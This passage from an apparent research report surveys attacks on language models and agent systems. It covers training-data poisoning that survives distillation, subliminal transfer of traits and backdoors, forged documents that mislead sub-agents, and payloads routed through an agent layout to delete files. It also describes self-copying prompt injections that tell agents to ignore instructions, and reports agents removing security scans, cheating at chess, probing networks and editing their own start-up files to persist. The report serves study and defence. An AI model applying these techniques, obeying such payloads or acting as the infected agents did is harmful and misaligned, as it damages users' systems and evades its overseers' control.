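The teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4 percent of its review summaries and the student in 76.9 percent. Neither advertised it on any other task. At the teacher's rate, about 350 of the student's 500 examples of review summaries would have contained the advertisement. Poisoned examples would therefore have risen from 0.25 percent of the teacher's data to about 7 percent of the student's.

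The rise from 69.4 to 76.9 percent is not convincing by itself, because results varied by 7 to 10 points between runs. However, the student also exceeded the teacher when the two came from different companies, with the rate rising from 55.6 to 74.6 percent for a student from Alibaba's Qwen family. With other payloads, the rate rose from 46.8 to 72.4 percent for unrequested meat dishes in recipe summaries and from 75.8 to 88.5 percent for code that generates easily guessed passwords.

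In another version, Chaudhari and colleagues spread 50 poisoned examples across all the student's tasks, then tested both models on tasks that neither had been trained on. The teacher advertised Gibble in 5.6 percent of its answers and the student in 33.4 percent. With another pair of models the rate rose 29-fold, but from a base of only 1.6 percent. A likely reason for the increase is that about two thirds of the student's training answers, across ten different tasks, contained an advertisement, compared with one in 200 of the teacher's training examples. In the student's data, an advertisement would have appeared to be a normal part of any answer.

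This experiment and the one by Liang and colleagues seem to give conflicting results on whether poison survives distillation, but they made different assumptions. Chaudhari and colleagues assume that the adversary can obtain sample prompts from the tasks on which the student will train. That is plausible for a product with an obvious purpose, such as a tool that summarises reviews, but less so for a general assistant, whose developer might ask the teacher about almost anything.

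The poisoned examples were also hard to spot. A language model had rewritten them repeatedly until another model rated them as barely biased. Their average perplexity was 7.8, against 14.1 for clean examples, so a filter that discards unnatural text would have kept them. A toxicity detector did not flag them, and a language model used to score bias gave them about the same scores as clean text. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general knowledge tests. Chaudhari and colleagues propose rules for each task, such as a ban on recommending other products in a review summary. A developer could enforce such a rule without knowing which company an adversary wants to promote.

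### Poison that appears in unrelated answers

An adversary who can't predict the prompts can instead make the payload appear in answers on any subject. Liang and colleagues did this by inserting the payload into ordinary answers in the teacher's training data, which raises q in the formula towards 1.

The payload's position made a large difference. The method looks for common phrases that many different continuations can follow. After such a phrase, no single continuation is much more likely than the rest, so the model readily learns to continue with the payload. The table gives the percentage of synthetic examples that contained the payload when 2 percent of the teacher's fine-tuning data was poisoned.

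| Position of the payload in the teacher's data | Opinion of a politician | False value for a mathematical constant | Praise for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| In separate questions and answers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| At the start of ordinary answers | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| At the end of ordinary answers | 78.0 | 0.2 | 73.4 |
| After selected common phrases | 85.6 | 62.4 | 87.8 |
| After selected phrases, with linking text as a disguise | 23.0 | 14.5 | 58.0 |

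This poison kept its strength through all five generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output, and in some cases it grew stronger.

The method has drawbacks for the adversary. Most of the backdoors meant to produce negative or unhelpful answers had worked almost every time on the first model, but the method reduced their success rate to between 18 and 64 percent. Liang and colleagues largely restored the rate by planting half of the poison in the ordinary way. The payload is also conspicuous. If more than half of a dataset's answers praise the same company, including answers about cooking or travel, anyone who reads a few dozen of them should notice.

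Disguising a payload with linking text can make it harder to detect, but also reduces its spread. Liang and colleagues built a detector that flags sudden changes in perplexity within a text. It caught 87 percent of payloads inserted at random positions but only 29 percent of those placed after selected phrases with linking text, and it wrongly flagged about 14 percent of clean examples. The table shows that the payload appeared less often in the synthetic data when linking text was used.

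### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Payloads such as an advertisement or a false constant are visible in the synthetic data, at least to someone who knows what to look for. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which the data contains no such visible payload. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists may start to name cats as its favourite animal, even though the lists never mention cats. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a Qwen model.

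*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments a preference for owls passed between models with the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues' theory accounts for this difference. A teacher's trait is a small shift in its internal numbers, and the shift slightly alters everything the teacher writes, including lists of numbers. If the student begins with the same internal numbers, learning to imitate any of that output shifts them in a similar direction, so the student picks up the trait. If the student begins with different numbers, there is no reason to expect the same training to produce the same shift.

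Later work found that a shared starting point helps greatly but isn't essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared small open models that differed in their starting numbers, training data, size or design. A run succeeded if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student were copies of one Pythia model, 97 percent of runs succeeded, with a median gain in those runs of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting numbers and received their training data in a different order, 19 percent succeeded, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between models of different designs, 14 percent succeeded, with a median gain of 2.5 points. All three rates were well above chance. Among the Pythia models, however, the strongest transfers between different models often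 came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Tang and colleagues observed it when they trained the whole model, so LoRA can't be the full explanation.

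Filtering fails here because no single example carries the trait. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random at those frequencies. In Pythia models the new lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect, which means much of the signal was in which numbers the teacher favoured. In OLMo, another family of open models, they kept only 5 to 36 percent. Earlier, when Cloud and colleagues shuffled a GPT-4.1 model's numbers across its answers, most of the effect disappeared. The signal thus seems to be partly in the frequencies and partly in the order, in proportions that vary from model to model, so a filter that deletes every mention of an animal does not remove it.

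A teacher model can pass on a trait even when the student writes all the text. In an increasingly common method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token in that text. Tang and colleagues removed passages that mentioned the animal and still found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In further tests, they also excluded the names of ten animals from the probabilities. The effect then shrank sharply but did not disappear between copies of the same model, and it almost disappeared when a smaller Pythia model taught a larger one.

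Dubiński and colleagues asked whether traits more serious than a harmless preference for bears can pass the same way. They trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on lists of numbers and the teacher's probabilities for them. Although the student had seen no names and no French, it answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's. Liang and colleagues had found that backdoors vanish from synthetic data because the trigger never comes up. Their method of counting poisoned examples would have found none in these lists either, even though the backdoor partly survived.

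In another test, the teacher cheated at a chess game it could not win honestly. Students trained on its lists of numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the same model without that training. Skills can pass through ordinary text too. One teacher was good at counting letters, and after a student trained on 11,000 of its answers to everyday requests, the student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent.

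These results came from favourable conditions. Teacher and student shared a base model, and the backdoor and chess results relied on the teacher's probabilities, which developers may not get if they buy only text from another company's model. The students also remained weaker than their teachers. In every experiment, the researchers gave the teacher its trait directly, by instruction, fine-tuning or adjusting its internal workings. Nobody has yet traced a trait from a web page planted by an outsider, through a teacher and unrelated data, to a student. The finding mainly means that developers cannot show a synthetic dataset is safe by inspecting it, and that a record of which model wrote the data may be more informative than the text.

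## Messages between agents that work together

In a multi-agent system, a payload can pass through several models within minutes as they work on the same request, whereas poison in training data can take months to reach users.

### How agents divide the work

An orchestrator is an agent that splits up a task and writes a brief for each worker. A worker, which products often call a sub-agent, is an agent that does one part of the task, such as reading a set of files. An aggregator combines the workers' reports into one result, though in many systems the orchestrator does this too. Dividing the work saves money because a cheap model can read while an expensive one plans. It also keeps the orchestrator's context short, since the orchestrator reads summaries instead of full documents.

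Suppose the hospital replaces its research agent with a system of this kind. The orchestrator gives each of five workers one infusion pump to research. The worker assigned the Tarrow finds the web page about the false recall and reports that the maker recalled the pump in March. The aggregator receives five reports of similar length and tone and ranks the Tarrow last. Only that worker read the page, so only it could have judged the page's quality, and workers usually run on the cheapest model in the system.

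### A careful orchestrator with a cheaper reader

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested how much depends on that worker. They used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents that can hand a search through many files to sub-agents. They wrote 180 questions about fictional events so that no model could know the answers from training. Each question offered two answers, such as which of two people designed a treaty. A folder held the genuine record that settled the question, other genuine files, and one or more forgeries supporting the wrong answer.

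One type of forgery was a note, supposedly by a senior archivist, claiming that people had misread the record. Another was a notice that a correction had replaced the record. A third type was a set of five documents that combined the note and the notice with later sources repeating the false answer. Every forgery contained two clues that it was fake. It was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the catalogue line that all genuine records had.

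In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the cheaper sub-agents were Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6-sol and the cheaper sub-agents were GPT-5.6-terra. The table gives the number of questions, out of 180, on which the forgery led to the wrong answer. A dash marks a combination that the researchers did not run.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Cheaper model works alone | Orchestrator uses the cheaper model | Orchestrator uses an equal model |
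|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five documents | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |

The errors almost disappeared when the sub-agent was as capable as the orchestrator, and there were none when the folder contained no forgery, so delegation alone did not cause them. In a simpler program that the researchers wrote themselves, Claude Opus 4.6 went wrong on 98 to 148 of the 180 questions when paired with each of three weaker sub-agents, but on only four when the sub-agent was a second copy of Opus 4.6.

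The title of the study is somewhat stronger than its results. Against the five documents, Haiku 4.5 alone gave 136 wrong answers and the whole system gave 75, so the system was considerably safer than its weakest member. Wang and Mannby also stress that orchestrators made only two errors in 1,080 trials when they read the documents directly. That count excludes the forgeries that orchestrators often believed, such as the correction notice that misled GPT-5.6-sol on 172 questions. When the researchers removed the two clues from this notice, both orchestrators accepted it almost every time, with or without a sub-agent. They acknowledge that delegation causes harm when a less careful reader is given a forgery that a more careful one would have caught.

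Claude Code lets researchers read the sub-agent's report, which shows what the orchestrator missed. When Opus 5 read the five forged documents itself, it pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 runs. Haiku 4.5, as the sub-agent, mentioned it in only 96 of its 180 reports. Opus 5 then gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 runs without this warning and in 21 of the 96 runs with it. Missing warnings therefore can't fully explain the wrong answers, and in the tests with the archivist's note, a missing warning made no significant difference.

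Wang and Mannby suspect that an orchestrator stops checking once it has a report. Opus 5 took an average of 6.3 rounds of tool use when it read the five-document folder itself and 3.2 when it delegated. They present this as a hypothesis because delegation also changes what the orchestrator sees. The attack's failure in a code repository, where a single search would have exposed the forgery, is consistent with the hypothesis.

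The researchers also tried a file containing an explicit instruction to AI readers, and the models resisted it in every test. The forgeries that worked contained no instructions and looked like ordinary records.

### From a misled worker to the aggregator

In a separate simulation by Wang and Mannby, an attacking agent argued with a worker until the worker changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The worker then wrote a report for an aggregator, which received neither the argument nor the original passage. Five models served as the aggregator: Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 had 180 trials and the others had 150 each, for a total of 780.

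When the worker was honest, no aggregator made an error. In the trials with an attacker, the worker gave in to the attacker 757 times, and the aggregator repeated the resulting error in 751 of those cases, or 99 percent. The rate was between 98 and 100 percent for every aggregator. Opus 5, one of the strongest models in the test, did no better than the much older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The figure is a poor measure of how gullible the aggregators were, because each had only one report about an invented event and nothing to compare it with. A person in that position would have repeated it too. The result does show that a capable model at the end of a chain offers no protection if it receives only conclusions. The first step was also unusually easy for the attacker, who could argue with the worker directly. An attacker who could only plant a file would presumably mislead fewer workers.

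When the aggregator had the original passage, all five models answered correctly in all 780 trials, although the attacker misled the workers as often as before. Wang and Mannby conclude that the aggregators' earlier errors came from a lack of evidence rather than poor judgement.

They also tested verifiers, agents that check an answer before the system uses it. In a simulation with three models, a verifier that quoted the source prevented every error. A verifier that only stated the correct answer did as well with two of the models but worse with GPT-4o-mini. This second verifier always had the right answer, but a real one might not.

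The same comparison in a working coding agent gave a less clear result. Without a verifier, the forgery succeeded on 15 of 40 questions. It succeeded on three when a verifier required the sub-agent to quote the original record, and on one when the verifier was told only that the folder might be unreliable. When the orchestrator had to read the record itself, it made no errors. Forty questions are too few to rank these methods. Every question also involved a forgery, so the test can't show how often a suspicious verifier would reject a genuine correction.

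### A colleague's word and a document

How much an agent trusts a false report depends partly on how the report arrives. An orchestrator usually receives a sub-agent's report as a tool result, the same form in which it receives search results or file contents. Agents can also send each other chat messages. When Wang and Mannby delivered the same false text in both ways, models accepted it in 102 of 120 cases (85 percent) as a tool result and in 18 of 39 cases (46 percent) as a message from a peer, though the second group is small. Models may accept tool results more often because they learn to treat them as facts, and because the tool-result label does not show that another model wrote the text.

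A comparison of 18 models found that those more easily misled by a forged document tended to be less easily misled by a peer's unsupported claim (correlation −0.76). Claude Sonnet 5 never gave up a correct answer when a peer contradicted it, but always did when shown the forged document. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave in to the peer in 51 percent of cases and to the document in 8 percent. A developer who has shown that a model resists a peer's false claims therefore knows little about how it handles a forged document.

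Access to the source again made the largest difference. In a related test of 13 models, an attacker posing as an expert cited support for the wrong answer. Without the original passage, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the attacker's answer on 179 of 180 questions. With the passage in context, only GPT-3.5-turbo, by far the oldest model, ever accepted it, doing so on 90 questions.

### Attacks planned around a system's layout

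Instructions are harder to pass along a chain of agents than claims are. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) first tried two attacks designed for single agents. These succeeded in 37 to 77 percent of attempts against single agents but never against three multi-agent frameworks. The comparison is uneven because an attack on a single agent counted as successful if the agent clicked on a malicious pop-up or gave a wrong answer, while an attack on a multi-agent system had to cause a harmful action, such as deleting a file. In one case, a pop-up misled the browsing agent in a framework called LangManus, but the instruction went no further.

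The researchers then designed an attack around the system's topology, meaning which agents pass work to which. In LangManus, they planted text that looked like an unfinished part of the task on a web page. Each agent then did its normal work with a request from its usual source. The browsing agent included the text in its report to the supervisor, which forwarded it to the planner. The planner decided the task required deleting a file and assigned the job to the file manager, which deleted it.

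An adversary needs to know the system's layout to plan such a route. Liang and colleagues worked it out by sending the system ordinary questions and asking every agent to add its name and role to the answer. The maps they drew from the replies scored 0.94 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. They then wrote a payload with one layer for each agent on the route, worded to suit that agent's job.

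They chose the route with a simple model of contamination. Each agent has a value T, from 0 for clean to 1 for fully contaminated, which changes in every round:

I = (average T of the agents it reads from)^p

new T = old T + (1 − old T) × I

Because the exponent p is greater than 1, weak contamination fades. Suppose an agent reads from two others, one fully contaminated and one clean, and p is 1.4. Its contamination value is 0.5^1.4 ≈ 0.38 after one round and about 0.61 after two. An agent whose only source is fully contaminated reaches 1 in the first round. The model predicts that clean sources dilute a payload, and that a chain in which each agent has only one source passes it on at full strength.

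In a chain of seven agents, the last agent's output still had a similarity of 0.90 to the original instruction, where 1 means identical. Yet chains were among the harder layouts to attack. An agent can refuse to carry out an instruction that the previous agent repeated accurately, and the similarity score doesn't measure such refusals.

The main experiment covered three frameworks, five layouts and three models, with 50 runs in each of 180 configurations. The target was an agent that could edit files and run commands but took requests only from other agents. The attack succeeded in 40 to 78 percent of runs. It succeeded more often when the instruction was harmless but irrelevant than when it was damaging. Layouts with a central agent that relays most messages were the most vulnerable, but the choice of model affected the results more than the layout did. Of the three models, all now old,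 Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the instruction most often, followed by DeepSeek-R1 and then GPT-4o.

When GPT-4o was tested in a framework called Magentic-One, more attempts failed at the first agent than at all the later ones combined. The harmless instruction got past the first agent in 64 percent of runs when it was in an image and 74 percent when it was in text. It reached its target in 48 to 58 percent of runs, depending on the layout.

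The attack depended on knowing the layout. When the researchers sent a payload to every agent without a planned route, harmful instructions succeeded in 2 to 8 percent of runs when agents were connected in a chain, down from 40 to 62 percent. In a densely connected layout, using the shortest route instead of the one the model recommended lowered the success of harmless instructions by 18 to 32 percentage points. These results matter most for products that anyone can query, because an outsider who can plant a web page but can't query a hospital's internal system would have to guess its layout.

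Liang and colleagues also attacked two popular open-source applications, mostly to bias the applications' conclusions. TradingAgents uses 12 agents that analyse a stock, debate it and decide whether to buy, sell or hold. GPT-Researcher uses eight agents to write research reports. The attack succeeded in eight of ten scenarios against TradingAgents and nine of ten against GPT-Researcher, a combined rate of 85 percent. A single attempt would succeed less often, because the researchers could revise each payload up to ten times and needed four rounds on average.

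Several scenarios show why adding agents does not necessarily add scrutiny. In TradingAgents, injected text in the summary of a news story about Nvidia steered the final decision on its shares. When false text entered the economic news, both sides of the debate relied on it and appeared to agree independently, and a second round of debate reinforced the error. In GPT-Researcher, polluted text from an editor agent passed a reviewer and then a publisher. In another scenario, agents researching different subtopics at the same time found the same planted claims, so the final report seemed to have several sources for them.

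In two of the three failures, the application saved the polluted text to a file that no agent read again, so it spread no further. In the third, the adversary tried to reach TradingAgents through price and volume data, but the software's numerical tables left hardly any room for text.

### Requests passed to an agent with more rights

The agent that could run commands in those experiments had no contact with users or the web, but this gave it little protection because it accepted work from agents that had such contact. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with one more step. An adversary persuades an agent with few rights, which then makes a request of an agent with more.

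Two standards make such requests easier to set up. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents a common way to use tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* presents as a complement to MCP, lets agents from different companies exchange information and coordinate their work. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an account through MCP, then uses A2A to hand the case to a billing agent that can issue refunds.

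A dishonest customer could exploit this arrangement without contacting the billing agent. If the customer's message tricks the support agent into requesting a refund, the billing agent receives that request from an agent it trusts. A2A lets agents prove their identity with a digital signature, but the signature on this request would be valid because the support agent did send it.

The adversary may also control one of the agents. PECB, a training and certification company, describes a demonstration in which a malicious remote agent got a financial assistant to buy shares without the user's approval. The remote agent could adapt its messages over several turns, and the user saw none of them.

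Written rules seem to be a weak barrier. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* tested 14 attack routes on a system of six agents whose instructions told them to stay within their roles. Two thirds of the agents still stepped outside their role under at least one route. When the researchers restricted the tools each agent could call, no agent gained rights it shouldn't have had. Software enforces a tool restriction, whereas an instruction works only if the model obeys it.

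In October 2026, news sites reported similar weaknesses in products that organisations use. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, had tested systems connected to Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* reports that all six acknowledged vulnerabilities related to MCP within five months. The malicious instruction often entered through a minor agent with weak filters or none, such as one that translates text or analyses data. That agent passed the instruction to the next agent as ordinary work. According to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, the second agent carried out the request because it trusted the first, although the system might have rejected the same request from an outsider.

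Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting", because the instruction enters through one protocol and exploits the trust built into another. The second system often has access that the attacker lacks. For example, an MCP server may store passwords and connect to services inside a company's network (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*).

The two flaws with published details are fairly conventional. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases followed redirects without properly checking where they led, so an attacker could make it contact internal addresses. Google rated the flaw 8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it by restricting the addresses the tool could contact. The other flaw, rated 2.7, was in a Rapid7 data-export tool and let attackers insert their own text into a database query, much as in SQL injection. Developers could fix both in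 ordinary code, without making any model better at recognising malicious instructions.

Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He is right about how the attack begins, but the new name is useful if it draws attention to the later steps. A company that thinks only of prompt injection may filter what enters its network from outside and leave messages between its own agents unchecked. The French article similarly says that each protocol protects its own entry point, but nobody monitors what passes between protocols.

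## Injected instructions that copy themselves

The adversary who attacked LangManus had to know how the system's agents were connected, because each agent on the route needed a separate layer of the payload. A self-copying payload, which can work without that knowledge, is an instruction that makes an agent, its host, do something for the adversary and also copy the payload to a place where another agent will read it.

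Suppose an adversary emails the hospital's purchasing agent, instructing it to prefer the rival pump and to include the whole email in every order it sends. The agent sends an order to a supplier, whose sales agent reads the email and includes it in its messages to other hospitals. The adversary has sent only one email and doesn't need to know that those hospitals exist. Without the instruction to include the email, the attack would have affected only the first order.

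Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have spread in a similar way for decades. A worm usually exploits a flaw in a program, whereas a self-copying payload can consist entirely of ordinary sentences that a model follows.

### Three ways of copying

Sometimes the software around the model copies the injected instructions. Many email assistants store incoming messages in a database and retrieve them when writing new messages. A planted email stays in that database word for word, whether or not any model has acted on it.

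In other attacks, the model itself produces the copy. Researchers have found strings of text that make a model repeat them as soon as they enter its context. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that these strings spread well but leave the agent unable to do anything else, so an adversary can't use the agent for a task. A plain instruction to repeat a passage is less reliable but leaves the agent able to do other work.

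The third way is persuasion. An agent reads another agent's message, adopts the goal it describes, records the goal in its own files and argues for it in later messages, often in new words. Papadopoulos and colleagues use "mind virus" for any idea or goal that spreads by making its hosts pass it on, and their experiments focus on persuasion.

The way a payload copies itself determines what can stop it. A warning may keep a model from being persuaded, but it does not remove text already stored in a database. False claims usually survive rewording, but a self-copying payload may not, because a summary can leave out the request to copy.

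### Morris II and Prompt Infection

In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented Morris II, a self-copying payload that targets email assistants. They named it after the Morris worm, which disabled a tenth of the internet in 1988, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*. They built their own email system for the test and attacked it in two ways.

One attack began with an email containing the payload. The victim's assistant stored the email in its database and later retrieved it to answer a request. GPT-4 or Gemini Pro then followed the payload and copied it into its response, along with private data from other emails. Nassi explains in Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* that this response infects a new host when the assistant sends it as a reply and the recipient's database stores it. The other attack hid the payload in an image and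 made the assistant forward the message to more addresses. The image travelled with the message, so the assistant did not have to write out the payload.

The researchers did not test Morris II on any publicly available email assistant, and nobody had found it outside the laboratory, according to IBM's *생성형 AI 시스템을 표적으로 삼는 악성 AI '웜'을 개발한 연구진*.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, applied the idea to several agents working for one user. Their payload tells each agent to ignore its original instructions, do a task suited to its role and pass the payload on. It also contains a shared note that each agent can add to. In a data theft attack, an agent that reads web pages picks up the payload and passes it to a database agent, which adds internal records to the note. A coding agent then writes a program that sends the note to the attacker. In a scam, the last agent leaves the payload out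 of its reply, so the user sees a malicious link but not the text that produced it.

To find out how much the copying contributed, Lee and Tiwari compared this payload with one that told the first agent to repeat a command to the second, without asking for further copies. They tested 360 combinations of user requests and attacks involving scams, malware and manipulated content. When every agent could see the full message history, the self-copying payload's success rate in these attacks was about 14 percent higher with GPT-4o and 209 percent higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents saw only part of the history, its success fell by about 20 percent, because the spread stopped if one agent failed to copy it. The other payload did much worse under this restriction and rarely got beyond two agents.

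In data theft attacks with a full message history and more than three agents, the payload that didn't copy itself did better than the one that did, by an average of 8.48 percent. Lee and Tiwari suggest that having to reproduce a long text gave each agent another chance to make a mistake in a task that already required several agents to cooperate.

In these tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks better overall than the newer GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o recognised and ignored them more often. Among the self-copying attacks that failed, GPT-4o had ignored the payload in 66 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 9 percent. A self-copying payload spreads only if the model carries out its instructions correctly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo often garbled the copy or made some other mistake.

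Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs. One resident started with the payload. It reached everyone in a town of 10 after an average of 4.7 turns and everyone in a town of 50 after about 11. The larger town took only slightly more than twice as long because each resident that received the payload also spread it, so the number carrying it could double in a turn.

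That result depended on the agents' memory. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen by how recent, relevant and important they were. A model rated importance from 1 to 10, and the payload that spread through the town also manipulated this rating. Without the manipulation, the number of infected agents soon dropped to zero, presumably because the agents stopped recalling the payload.

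As a defence, Lee and Tiwari proposed LLM Tagging, in which the software marks each agent's output so that the next agent can distinguish it from the user's words. Neither tagging nor the existing defences they tried could prevent the attack alone, but combining tagging with those defences gave strong protection. Tagging may have fallen short because, as Ye and colleagues found, the way a passage sounds can influence a model more than its label does.

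### OpenAI's automated attacker

Two years later, OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model that searches for prompt injections, to find self-copying payloads that worked on much newer models. OpenAI trains GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models. It rewards GPT-Red for causing a failure and the defenders for resisting and finishing their original task. Each exercise specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file.

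*AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered these self-copying injections in June 2026, while preparing GPT-5.6 to resist attacks. OpenAI had required that a successful injection also make the model repeat it where others could read it. The result therefore shows that an automated search can find such injections, but it does not suggest that ordinary injections start copying themselves unprompted.

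In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. The email contained a hidden request to reply only in Spanish and to quote the entire message at the end, supposedly so a scheduling system could index it. The assistant did both, so its reply sent a copy of the request to the trainer's office. The copy would not have looked strange to a person, since email replies often quote the message they answer.

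Other payloads did more damage. A fake system warning in a dataset led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. A false note about condensing the conversation led another agent to remove a security scan from a build script, which controls how software is assembled. A series of apparently related messages in Slack, a workplace chat program, drew an agent away from its task until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection. The Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5, while the email and file attacks worked on research models based on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

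OpenAI published these results on 25 September 2026 as *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. Cross (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the published examples show one agent reproducing the payload, not a chain of agents passing it along. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. The trainer's email could start a chain only if the office had its own agent, that agent read and obeyed the quoted text below the reply, and its next message carried the text to someone new.

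OpenAI now includes self-copying attacks in its training and expects its future models to resist them better. Cross reports that outside commentators doubt training will be enough and want companies to limit which agents can write files or send messages.

### An idea spreads through a coding team

In an August 2026 study, Papadopoulos and colleagues followed payloads from agent to agent. In their first set-up, six copies of a model worked on a shared software project. The agents took jobs from a common list, edited the same files and could send each other private messages, and each had a memory file for notes. The researchers changed one agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, to describe an idea and instruct the agent to convert the others to it. That agent's only tool was messaging.

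The researchers tried two harmless ideas, whale welfare and AI welfare, and two harmful ones, the dominance of a single country and the dominance of AI over people. Because nobody could predict which wording would spread, they had another model, Kimi K2.5, write variants. They tested these on agents, kept the ones that spread best and repeated the process.

At the end, the researchers told the agents that their context was about to be erased and gave them one last chance to write notes. Another model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, which required notes that clearly argued for the idea. This strict test can miss cases. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 did not record the AI welfare idea, but the researchers attribute this mainly to the model's limited ability.

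The harmless ideas spread in nearly every model. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

Even a harmless idea can thoroughly derail a project, as it did for a team of Haiku agents. The infected agent opened with a poetic question about whales, and the others answered in the same style. It then proposed work on recordings of whale calls. Agents that had started clean exchanged technical specifications for the calls and wrote translation code. They also planned to contact whale researchers but couldn't because they had no email.

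In trials with the AI dominance payload, Gemini agents stopped their assigned work, wrote manifestos and altered start-up files so that the message would persist. In one of 20 trials, they also probed the network of the cloud server they ran on. Agents often discussed converting or "purging" other agents that had not joined, including in conversations between agents that had all started without the payload.

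Most of the spread, however, came directly from the first agent. When the researchers let it contact only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest, the payload usually failed at the second hop. The experiment also started with an agent that the adversary fully controlled. An outsider who can only plant a web page would first have to get an agent to accept the payload.

### A chain of agents that forget

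The second set-up tested whether a payload could survive many hops among agents that had little contact with each other. Agents exchanged messages in pairs for one session, then lost their context and kept only what was in their files.

Papadopoulos and colleagues modelled these agents on OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents. Each agent had a memory file, empty at first, and a file named SOUL.md, which described its character and goals. Both were persistent files, which an agent can edit and which remain available in its later sessions. The software inserted SOUL.md into the system prompt every time the agent started, but the agent had to open the memory file itself.

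The researchers wrote the payload into one agent's SOUL.md and paired that agent with several clean ones in separate sessions. They then paired the newly infected agents with more clean ones, repeating this for up to ten hops. The infection rate at each hop was the share of clean agents that took up the payload and were set to pass it on.

Here the researchers added payloads that demanded an action. One had the agent create a text file advertising a cryptocurrency. Another altered a programming tool so that it silently marked every file the user saved to a project. A third deleted files from the user's home directory, and a fourth downloaded and ran a script from an unknown source. The search found wording that spread all four on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A payload for stealing passwords and other secrets never spread on Haiku, but had some success on Gemini.

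The successful payloads presented the action as useful. The file-deletion payload described the files as rubbish left by the computer's previous user. Several also told agents that they would lose their context and that only what they wrote down would survive. Infection rates fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. Agents infected with the download payload ran the script less often than they passed the payload on, because some inspected the script first.

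Where an agent stored the payload made a large difference to the next hop. The table gives percentages for the action payloads.

| Where the host kept the payload | Share of later hosts | Next agent infected | Failed because of the host | Failed because of the next agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, written by the researchers | – | 61 | 1 | 38 |
| SOUL.md, written during an earlier hop | 88 | 55 | 23 | 22 |
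| Other files | 12 | 17 | 68 | 14 |

Most of the gap between 55 and 17 percent arises because agents with the payload in a file other than SOUL.md often overlooked or dismissed it when the next session began, and never mentioned it. Without the cases that failed because of the host, the infection rate is about 71 percent for SOUL.md and 55 percent for other files. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions would therefore have removed the best place to hide the payload, though not the only one.

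### Messages that drift

Ideas were harder to keep intact than actions. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved the payloads from the coding team into the chain, some kept spreading but lost their content. An early message about American dominance told agents that their existence depended on America's technology, but several hops later agents were telling each other that they depended on the Linux operating system. A payload about AI rights dropped its stance on rights and became a pledge to treat the next agent's mind as real and to ask that agent to do the same.

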